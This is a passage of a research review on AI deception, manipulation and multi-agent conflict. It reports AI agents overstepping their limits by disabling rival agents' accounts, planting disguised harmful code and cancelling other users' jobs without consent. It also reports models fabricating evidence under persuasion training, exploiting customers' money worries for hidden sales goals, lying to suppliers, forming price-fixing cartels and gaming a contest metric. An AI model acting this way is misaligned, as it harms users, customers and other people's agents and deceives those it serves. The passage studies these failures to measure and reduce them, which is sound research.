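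Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would reward such behaviour in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the full set, and choosing from more answers made little difference. So the model didn't strongly reward disempowerment, as raw thumbs-up data might, but it didn't discourage it either. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grading was noisy, so the result only roughly indicates what training would do.

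### Asking for the rating later

Users who regretted sending a message rated the conversation differently once they had seen the consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose training chatbots on ratings made with hindsight. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next. A person or another language model then rates the conversation after seeing this simulated outcome.

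Let s be the facts about the world and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the benefit the user can expect if the facts are s and they act on state of mind z. An immediate rating approximates the *foresight value*:

E_{s ~ b(·|z)}[EU(s, z)]

Here b is what the user believes about the facts, which the chatbot can change by lying. The *hindsight value* replaces the user's beliefs with those of the simulator, P:

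E_{s ~ P}[EU(s, z)]

The simulator has no access to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't raise the rating by making the facts seem better than they are. It can still affect the user's decision, which is the purpose of giving advice.

One of the experiments simulated a shop in which the chatbot could see the details of three products and the customer could not. The benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature they needed. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

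Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer believes that television is the cheapest suitable choice, the foresight value is 1 but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth and the customer buys nothing, both values are 0. The lie is therefore rated higher than the truth immediately, but lower in hindsight.

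Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models in this shop and in similar settings for recommending restaurants and university courses. A larger Llama model simulated both the user and the outcomes. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the real benefit to customers fell, eventually below zero in the shop. With hindsight ratings, both rose and the real benefit became positive. In one example like the television case, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

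Models trained with hindsight in the shop also did better on general tests of truthfulness, invented facts, sycophancy and privacy, whereas training on immediate ratings made performance worse. In a study with human participants, the hindsight-trained chatbot increased both people's satisfaction and the benefit they actually received.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator need not be perfectly accurate, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort an outcome that doesn't depend on its claims. But an inaccurate simulator can still reward bad advice. The simulation must also run long enough to show the relevant consequence. For example, a false booking confirmation would earn a poor rating if the simulated user arrived at the hotel and found no reservation. But if the chatbot had persuaded the user not to travel, the simulation might never show that the booking had failed.

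Hindsight works best when the consequences are clear and the user's standards stay the same, as when someone buys a television. It may not help users who still believe a conspiracy theory months later, since they may remain grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Later ratings could also reward the chatbot for changing what users want, just as a long horizon can reward a recommender for doing so. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem in their formulas by treating the user's preferences as fixed.

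## Models trained to change another party's beliefs or decisions

A model trained as a sales agent, negotiator or debater can earn its reward by changing the other party's mind, whereas a chatbot trained on approval earns it by pleasing the user. When influence is the task, a developer can't remove the incentive to influence without abandoning the task, and can only try to control what kind of influence training favours.

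### A courtroom with fixed evidence

In an open debate, a persuader may bring in any fact, so invented ones are hard to detect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem with a game based on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 games has a case summary and a fixed list of evidence. One language model plays the prosecutor, who sees the list, and another plays a juror, who sees only the summary and the prosecutor's arguments. After each of three rounds, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty.

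The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small open models from Alibaba, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. A neutral juror started at 0.5. A stubborn juror started at 0.1 and had instructions to demand overwhelming proof. The prosecutors trained for 100 steps with the reward

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1r

Here μ₀ is the probability of guilt that the juror assigns at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and r is a score for using the right format. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty or on whether the defendant was guilty.

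A language model then checked each game for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. Others are coercive, such as telling the juror what to believe or misstating the burden of proof. The other 31 count as acceptable, but they include time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and cues that often work unconsciously. Some of these would fail Akbulut and colleagues' standard of rational persuasion, so the audit may understate how much manipulation there was.

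### More persuasion, more invented evidence

With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. The 4B prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training with the neutral juror, and in almost all games after training with the stubborn one, who was harder to convince.

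In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a room that one of the men had unlocked. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and remarked that there was no confession. The trained 4B prosecutor then produced a note in one defendant's handwriting that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the trial took place before 1914.

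This juror was unusually easy to fool because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to challenge it. The game shows what training can do when the listener can't check anything, and fabrication might work less well in a real court. But many customers are in a similar position to the juror, since only the seller knows the product well. Fabrication also spread to two games that the models had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutrition advice. The 8B model's fabrications more than doubled in these games.

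### Honest arguments paid too

To find out which strategies went with a high reward, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games played under various instructions, some of which told the prosecutor to use only one strategy. A simple correlation could mislead, because a strong case will convince the juror whatever the prosecutor does. They therefore removed the average effects of the case, the model and the instructions from the juror's final belief, and did the same for each strategy's use. The adjusted correlation for strategy k is

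r_k = Corr(x̃_k, ỹ)

where x̃_k is what remains of the strategy's use and ỹ is what remains of the final belief. A positive value means that the juror tended to end up more convinced when the prosecutor used the strategy than the case and set-up would predict.

Misrepresentation, inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the highest correlations. Logical argument also had a positive correlation, as did anchoring, which means giving the juror an early piece of information as a reference point. Training could therefore have raised the reward through better arguments, but the reward didn't favor them, and a fake confession may be easier to come up with than a better argument. The correlations don't prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind, because a prosecutor that invents evidence may also argue more forcefully in other ways.

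### Lies and mistakes

A fabricated claim is a lie only if the model can tell that it is false. Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of three training stages and asked the models whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, it saw the trial up to just before the claim had appeared and was told to answer truthfully for the court record.

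As training went on, the fabrications became easier to recognize, but the models became worse at recognizing them outside the trial. The models also accepted more fabrications as true inside the trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are hallucinations, meaning that the model doesn't notice it has made something up. The test outside the trial supports this, because the model has no juror to convince there. The test inside the trial is harder to interpret, because a model that says its own fabrication is true may know that it isn't.

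Because the reward is the same in either case, training can make a model careless with evidence even if it never plans to deceive anyone.

### Rules and demonstrations wear off

Wei and colleagues first told the prosecutor which strategies were allowed and which were forbidden. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. They then also trained the models to imitate 614 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini that contained no misaligned strategies, and the reductions were 45.1% for the 4B model and 16.4% for the 8B model.

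Once the models were trained on the juror's belief alone, they quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. In its written reasoning for one game, the 4B model committed to "No false claims or misrepresentation". It then presented an invented letter dated 1 November 1849, supposedly a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

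### A price on each misaligned strategy

The next remedy changed the reward by subtracting 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditing model found. After 200 steps, the results were:

| Prosecutor | Misaligned strategies per game | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, rules only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8B, rules only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | +31.0% |
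| 8B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without rules or penalties, the shift grew by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model, so honesty substantially reduced the gain. In the stolen-clothes case, however, a 4B prosecutor trained with penalties and demonstrations kept to the real evidence, and the juror still reached 0.82 after two rounds.

Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, while distortion was harder to remove. The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest argument would move the stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.8, and a forged document would move the juror to 0.95. The reward is then 0.70 for honesty and 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 for forgery, so honesty gets the higher reward. But if the real evidence is weak and honest argument moves the juror only to 0.3, the reward for honesty falls to 0.20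 while the reward for forgery stays at 0.55. The penalty therefore deters forgery least when the case is weakest, which is when the defendant is most likely to be innocent. It also counts each strategy only once per game, so further fabrications don't increase it.

The same model played the juror, set the penalties and measured the misaligned strategies that remained, so a prosecutor could have learned to mislead in ways that this model misses. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 30 games, but reviewing verdicts it had already given may have made them more likely to agree.

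Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors to recognize fabricated claims while training them to persuade. These prosecutors became almost perfect at recognizing fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The prosecutors trained with penalties behaved better without getting much better at recognizing fabrications. In this game, changing the reward improved behavior much more than teaching the model to recognize fabrications did.

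### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Another approach is to reward a persuader for leaving the listener with accurate beliefs. The house-selling and nutrition games come from Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, who developed a measure called belief misalignment:

(1/n)(‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here φ is the list of true facts, coded as 0 or 1, and n is the number of messages the speaker sends. The listener's beliefs are b₀ at the start and b_n at the end, and the bars denote the sum of the gaps between beliefs and facts. Suppose a house is small and has no garage, and a buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in both "it is big" and "it has a garage". The total gap is 1. If two vague messages about "ample room" raise the buyer's belief that the house is big to 0.9, the gap becomes 1.4 and the score is 0.2. The measure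 can therefore detect a misleading impression even if no single sentence is false. Its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.788, higher than that of the four other measures tested.

By a simpler count, eight language models deceived the listener in about 26% of their messages across four tasks, without any instruction to deceive. Safety training didn't reliably reduce deception. In the nutrition game, where honesty suited the task, a large Llama model scored 0.52 before instruction tuning (training to follow instructions) and 0.33 after it. In the house game, where a false impression could help the sale, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.20 to 0.67. The untuned model may have scored lower there just because it was worse at selling.

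Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reduce belief misalignment in the house game. A small Llama model trained this way scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for its instruction-tuned counterpart. They report no significant loss of performance, but the task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. Imitating a filtered set of dialogues reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 and kept the task reward at 0.52, which may be a better compromise.

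This approach requires a list of the true facts, which is feasible to compile for a house with five known features but much harder for a political argument.

### Competing for buyers, voters and attention

Companies already train models on how well their messages perform. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, which Meta trained this way to write advertisements and then tested in randomized trials.

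In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how training models to persuade affects their honesty. Two small models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The model then trained to imitate the version most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

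With text feedback, the trained models won between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons with the originals. The table shows how often another language model found each problem in their messages:

| Problem | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
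| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the increases were small. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing that El and Zou highlight is about three more misleading pitches per thousand. One of those pitches described a watch case as "silicone" when the product description didn't mention the material. With a different simulated audience, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populist rhetoric is also a doubtful sign of misalignment because, as El and Zou acknowledge, it can reflect genuine public feeling.

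These effects are far smaller than those in the courtroom game. One likely reason is that the models imitated preferred messages in a single pass over the data, whereas the prosecutors could keep trying new tactics and getting rewarded for them. The experiment also can't show a race to the bottom between companies, because the competing messages in training came from the same model and no rival adapted its strategy.

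The gain in persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales text to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

### Changing real people's minds

The largest test on people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied 76,977 British adults. Most discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement with statements on the issue before and after. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

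Selecting replies with the reward model increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 percentage points on average. The effect of a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model. Models that leading companies had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points. A follow-up of people who had talked to GPT-4o without the reward model found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

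The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and selection with the reward model made the open models produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that increased persuasion made the models' claims less accurate. This resembles the courtroom result, but with human readers who were free to doubt the claims. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

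### Spotting a hidden sales goal

People may not notice when a chatbot is manipulating them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people for *The Siren Song of LLMs* and found that participants often missed flattery and other subtle tactics or took them for normal chatbot behaviour. An outside auditor may therefore have to detect manipulation from the conversation alone.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options a model recommended without a sales goal, then told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

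Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to do it. To distinguish this exploitation from ordinary selling, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with customers who said it was no problem. In the open models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploiting the customer's remark about money by 10.4 percentage points more when the customer said money was tight. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies.

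Small classifiers trained on labelled examples distinguished exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and 83% when also given the customer's message. General-purpose language models without this training reached at most 62%. The classifiers also worked on replies from models that were not in their training data, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from it. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one of the best classifiers caught about 67% of them, but about a third of the replies it flagged were not exploitative.

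It was harder to tell whether the business had set the goal. Jiang and colleagues measured this by how often a classifier scores a reply written with a sales goal higher than one written without, so guessing would score 50%. The score was above 93% when the assistant could be open about its goal, but fell to between 53% and 61% when it was told to hide it. Training the classifier on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score for hidden goals to 84%.

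Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their assistants' sales goals. But all the goals in their study came from written instructions. A model trained to increase sales could learn to exploit customers without being told to. The business could register its goals truthfully and not know that its assistant was doing this.

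## Agents that shape, block or bind other agents

The simulated juror in the courtroom game changed its verdict during a trial but did not learn from one trial to the next. Many other actors do learn, and they repeat actions that were rewarded before. An agent that shares an environment with a learner can therefore influence the learner's future behaviour by making some of the learner's actions more rewarding than others. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the agents are not opponents.

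### Learning through another agent's learning

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, played over and over. *LOQA* (2024), which presents one of the newer shaping methods, uses these rewards, with agent 1's first in each pair:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives the other agent 2, so both do better if both cooperate.

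Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent trained this way a naive learner. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. At each update, naive agent 1 changes θ₁ by δ∇_θ₁V₁, a small step, scaled by δ, in the direction that would raise V₁ if θ₂ stayed fixed.

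Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, maximizes agent 1's reward after agent 2 has taken one learning step of its own:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇_θ₂V₂

Here η is the size of agent 2's step. If that step is small, the expression is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇_θ₂V₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

δ∇_θ₁V₁ + δη(∇_θ₂V₁)ᵀ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂

The first term is the naive update. In the second term, ∇_θ₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∇_θ₁∇_θ₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. (LOLA omits the effect of θ₁ on ∇_θ₂V₁.) A LOLA agent will therefore give up some reward now if that teaches agent 2 to behave in a way that gives the LOLA agent more reward later.

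A simplified, invented case shows the two terms pulling in opposite directions. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a share θ₂ of rounds. Agent 1 answers cooperation with cooperation with probability θ₁, and always answers defection with defection. Over many rounds, the average rewards are:

V₁ = −2 + 2θ₂ − θ₁θ₂

V₂ = −2 − θ₂ + 2θ₁θ₂

Let θ₁ and θ₂ both be 0.5. Returning cooperation lowers agent 1's payoff, so its naive gradient is −θ₂ = −0.5 and a naive learner would reciprocate less. But agent 2's gradient is 2θ₁ − 1, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if agent 1 reciprocates more than half the time. The shaping term is η × (2 − θ₁) × 2 = 3η. If η is 0.5, the total gradient is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and agent 1 reciprocates more.

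In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners with exact gradients learned to defect and earned about −2 per round. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, copying each other's last move, and so cooperated most of the time. LOLA also earned more than a naive learner and had the highest average reward in a tournament of learning methods. Foerster and colleagues also got LOLA agents to cooperate in a grid world, even when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour.

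LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This may be why LOLA can push agents away from outcomes that would otherwise be stable. *COLA* tries to make each agent's assumption about the other match how the other learns.

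### Cooperation or extortion

Agents that can shape others don't always end up sharing the gains equally. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can adopt a strategy that holds the other player to a smaller share. With the rewards above, agent 1 could cooperate 80% of the time after both cooperated, 50% after only agent 2 cooperated, 30% after only agent 1 cooperated, and never after both defected. The average rewards then depend on agent 2 as follows:

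| Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 2's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −2 |
| Half the time, at random | −1.36 | −1.79 |
| Always | −0.71 | −1.57 |

Agent 2 earns more the more it cooperates, so a naive learner would learn to cooperate all the time. But agent 1's gain over mutual defection is always three times agent 2's. If both cooperated, each would get −1. Agent 1 gets this unequal result without deception, by making cooperation agent 2's best option.

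Chris Lu and colleagues reported in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) that an agent learned this kind of extortion against naive learners. Their method treats each of the opponent's learning updates as one move in a longer game, so the agent's reward reflects the whole learning process. The longer horizon matters for the same reason as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where an outer loop revealed incentives that a one-step horizon had hidden.

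*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted this approach to language models, since LOLA's second derivatives are impractical to calculate for networks of that size. In the prisoner's dilemma and other competitive games, the trained models steered other learning models into outcomes that the trained models could exploit. In games where coordination helped both sides, they steered the others towards coordination. These are tiny games in which the opponent keeps training while it plays. A deployed language model usually doesn't update its parameters during a negotiation, although its developer may later train on the record.

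### Rewarding influence and paying for it

LOLA agents influence others because doing so raises their ordinary reward. Some researchers have instead built influence into the design, either by rewarding it directly or by letting agents reward one another.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues took the first route in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). On top of its ordinary reward, agent k earns a bonus for affecting what another agent j does:

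D_KL[p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s)]

The first distribution is what agent j is likely to do given agent k's actual action. The second averages agent j's likely behavior over all the actions agent k might have taken, as a counterfactual baseline. D_KL measures how far apart the two are. If agent j would otherwise turn left half the time, and agent k's action makes it turn left 90% of the time, the bonus is about 0.37.

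Groups trained with the bonus collected more reward than ordinary learners in two games about shared resources. In one of them, an agent learned to move only when it was going after apples, so a neighbour could infer from its movements that there were apples out of view. This influence was helpful, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether influence helps. Agent k would receive the same 0.37 if agent j turned left to escape an attack. The results may therefore depend on the games, in which sending a useful signal was an easy way to influence others.

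The second route is to let agents reward one another. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues had each agent learn an additional function that rewards other agents for their actions. The recipient learns from these rewards plus its own reward from the environment. The giver adjusts the rewards it gives by working out how they will change the recipient's next learning step, much as LOLA does, but it also incurs a penalty for giving them.

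In the prisoner's dilemma above, agent 1 gains 2 whenever agent 2 cooperates, and agent 2 loses 1. If agent 1 paid agent 2 1.5 to cooperate, each would be 0.5 better off. Unlike extortion, the payment is open, and agent 2 still gets at least what it could have earned without the payment. But the design protects only the two parties. For example, two sellers could pay each other to keep prices high, which would hurt their customers.

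### Three agents and one backend

Today's language-model agents also interact in shared codebases, markets and calendars, where nobody has designed a reward for how they treat each other. Recent experiments place already-trained agents in such settings and give them goals in a prompt, without rewarding them for achieving those goals. The findings therefore show how current models behave when given an outcome goal, but they don't show that a training reward caused the behaviour.

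Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case where the agents' goals could not all be met. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on a shared machine, and each was told to rewrite the backend of the same software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

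Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Much of this behavior restricted other agents, and disguising the code was also deceptive.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one agent gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or remained unresolved. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

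The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended, so it overstates how peaceful they were. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at getting along, and that they can take forceful action faster. The agents sometimes recognized what they were doing. One running on Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then wondered whether an endless conflict would be worse.

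In a typical truce, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They removed their harmful code, apologized in writing and asked a human to step in. Several groups running on Mythos 5 settled the conflict themselves through a performance contest between the languages. In one such group, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be "seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then gave up the tasks their users had set them. Even a peaceful settlement can therefore involve hidden influence and leave two users without what they asked for.

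The set-up made conflict likely because the agents had incompatible tasks, could lock each other out, and had no rule for handling a clash. Anthropic based the set-up on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the shares of truces and lockouts apply to this arrangement, not to ordinary office work.

Agents can also crowd each other out without trying to control anyone. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The blocked jobs were a side effect, since an empty queue would have served each agent just as well.

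Some models are easier to deceive than others. Anthropic tested this with a listener that chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could spot the liar when its reports contradicted the others. As the rate of lying rose, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. An agent that could gain by misleading its neighbours would therefore have more incentive to do so if they were Sonnet models.

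### Vending machines with rivals

In business, an agent may gain more by controlling its rivals than by getting rid of them, which was each agent's aim in the turf war. Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. It starts with $500, and the Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that it is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade and send each other money.

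Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 tried several ways of controlling the other actors in these simulations. The model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". A shop that buys its stock from a rival cannot sell for much less than the rival charges it, so the rival can influence the shop's prices.

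Fable 5 was also the only model to propose price-fixing agreements in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

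Models with the same goal can quickly switch from cooperating to competing. In an Arena round in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. The agreement made undercutting profitable because it kept the other two models' prices from falling. If every customer bought from the cheapest vending machine, the one-cent difference would have raised Sol's share of sales from a third to 100% and almost tripled its profit.

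Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed adds that Opus 5 lied to suppliers and tied wholesale discounts to retail prices, which can stop a rival from undercutting. These results come from a single round, so they can't show which model breaks agreements more often in general, or whether breaking them helped.

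Agents can restrain each other's pricing without exchanging messages. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly, by watching the public listings. Every seller in such a group gains when the others don't undercut it, and only the buyers are worse off.

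### Overriding other people's agents

Agents can also interfere with each other when they aren't rivals in a business game. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents everyday tasks for different users who had to share something. They compared a single coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They are releasing most of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

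In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight. The jobs shared a computing budget too small for all of them, and any agent could cancel or shrink another's jobs. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen did so without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, compared with 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for Claude Opus 5.

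Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total score than episodes of the same scenario without it. This doesn't prove that the cancellations raised the score, but it suggests that training these agents on the total value of completed jobs could reinforce cancelling other people's work without asking. Restraint had no such advantage. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved only 30% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. Much of the shortfall came from the many agents in large teams that never acted, rather than from conflict.

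Adding a lead agent to direct the others can recover some of that value. Teams of Claude agents did better at every size when they had a lead with no jobs of its own. In teams of four and eight, a lead told to rank jobs by value outperformed the coordinator.

In another environment, groups of 4, 8 or 16 users had their agents arrange a shared food order or a booking. One user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Paliskara and colleagues counted an agent's change as an override if it went against the request and left that user worse off, such as deleting the dish they had asked for. Depending on the model, at least one override occurred in 65% to 77% of team episodes. Teams honoured the request about half as often as a coordinator did. The agents also made unsupported claims about people, which Claude Opus 5, acting as the judge, found in 58% of the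 Opus 5 teams' episodes and 53% of the Sonnet 5 teams' episodes.

Overriding someone's dinner request this way need not be an attempt to control anybody. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of episodes that agent ordered before the message reached it. Groups honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had received the message before ordering, and 19% to 36% of the time when it hadn't.

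The researchers reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed. With no other change, 45.5% of these episodes succeeded for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. When the system blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the figures rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. Written rules against overriding others also helped, but overrides persisted. A small change to the ordering system thus prevented many failures that one might have expected to require a change in the agents' motives.

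A language model also judged whether an agent had consented to losing a job. Paliskara and colleagues did not check these judgements, or the ones about invented claims, against human judgements. They scored the outcomes mechanically, so the gap between teams and coordinators doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

### Is ruthless play what the prompt asked for?

Bluffing at poker doesn't make a player a liar in any sense that matters. Similarly, if a user tells a model to make as much money as possible in a simulated business and scores it on nothing else, hard bargaining and broken deals arguably shouldn't count against it. Real businesses do such things, and a model that plays a ruthless shopkeeper well in a game may be doing what the user wants. Fable 5's reasoning gives this objection some support, because it considered not paying refunds on the ground that the customers were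 "part of the simulation anyway".

But models given the same goal of making money chose different means. GPT-5.5 refused every price-fixing agreement in the runs with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking by Opus 4.8 of the kind the company had found in three earlier Claude models. Fable 5 was more ruthless but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

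Fable 5 also recognized some limits on what it should do in the game. Early in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that the model avoids behavior that is easy to detect more than behavior that is harmful, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

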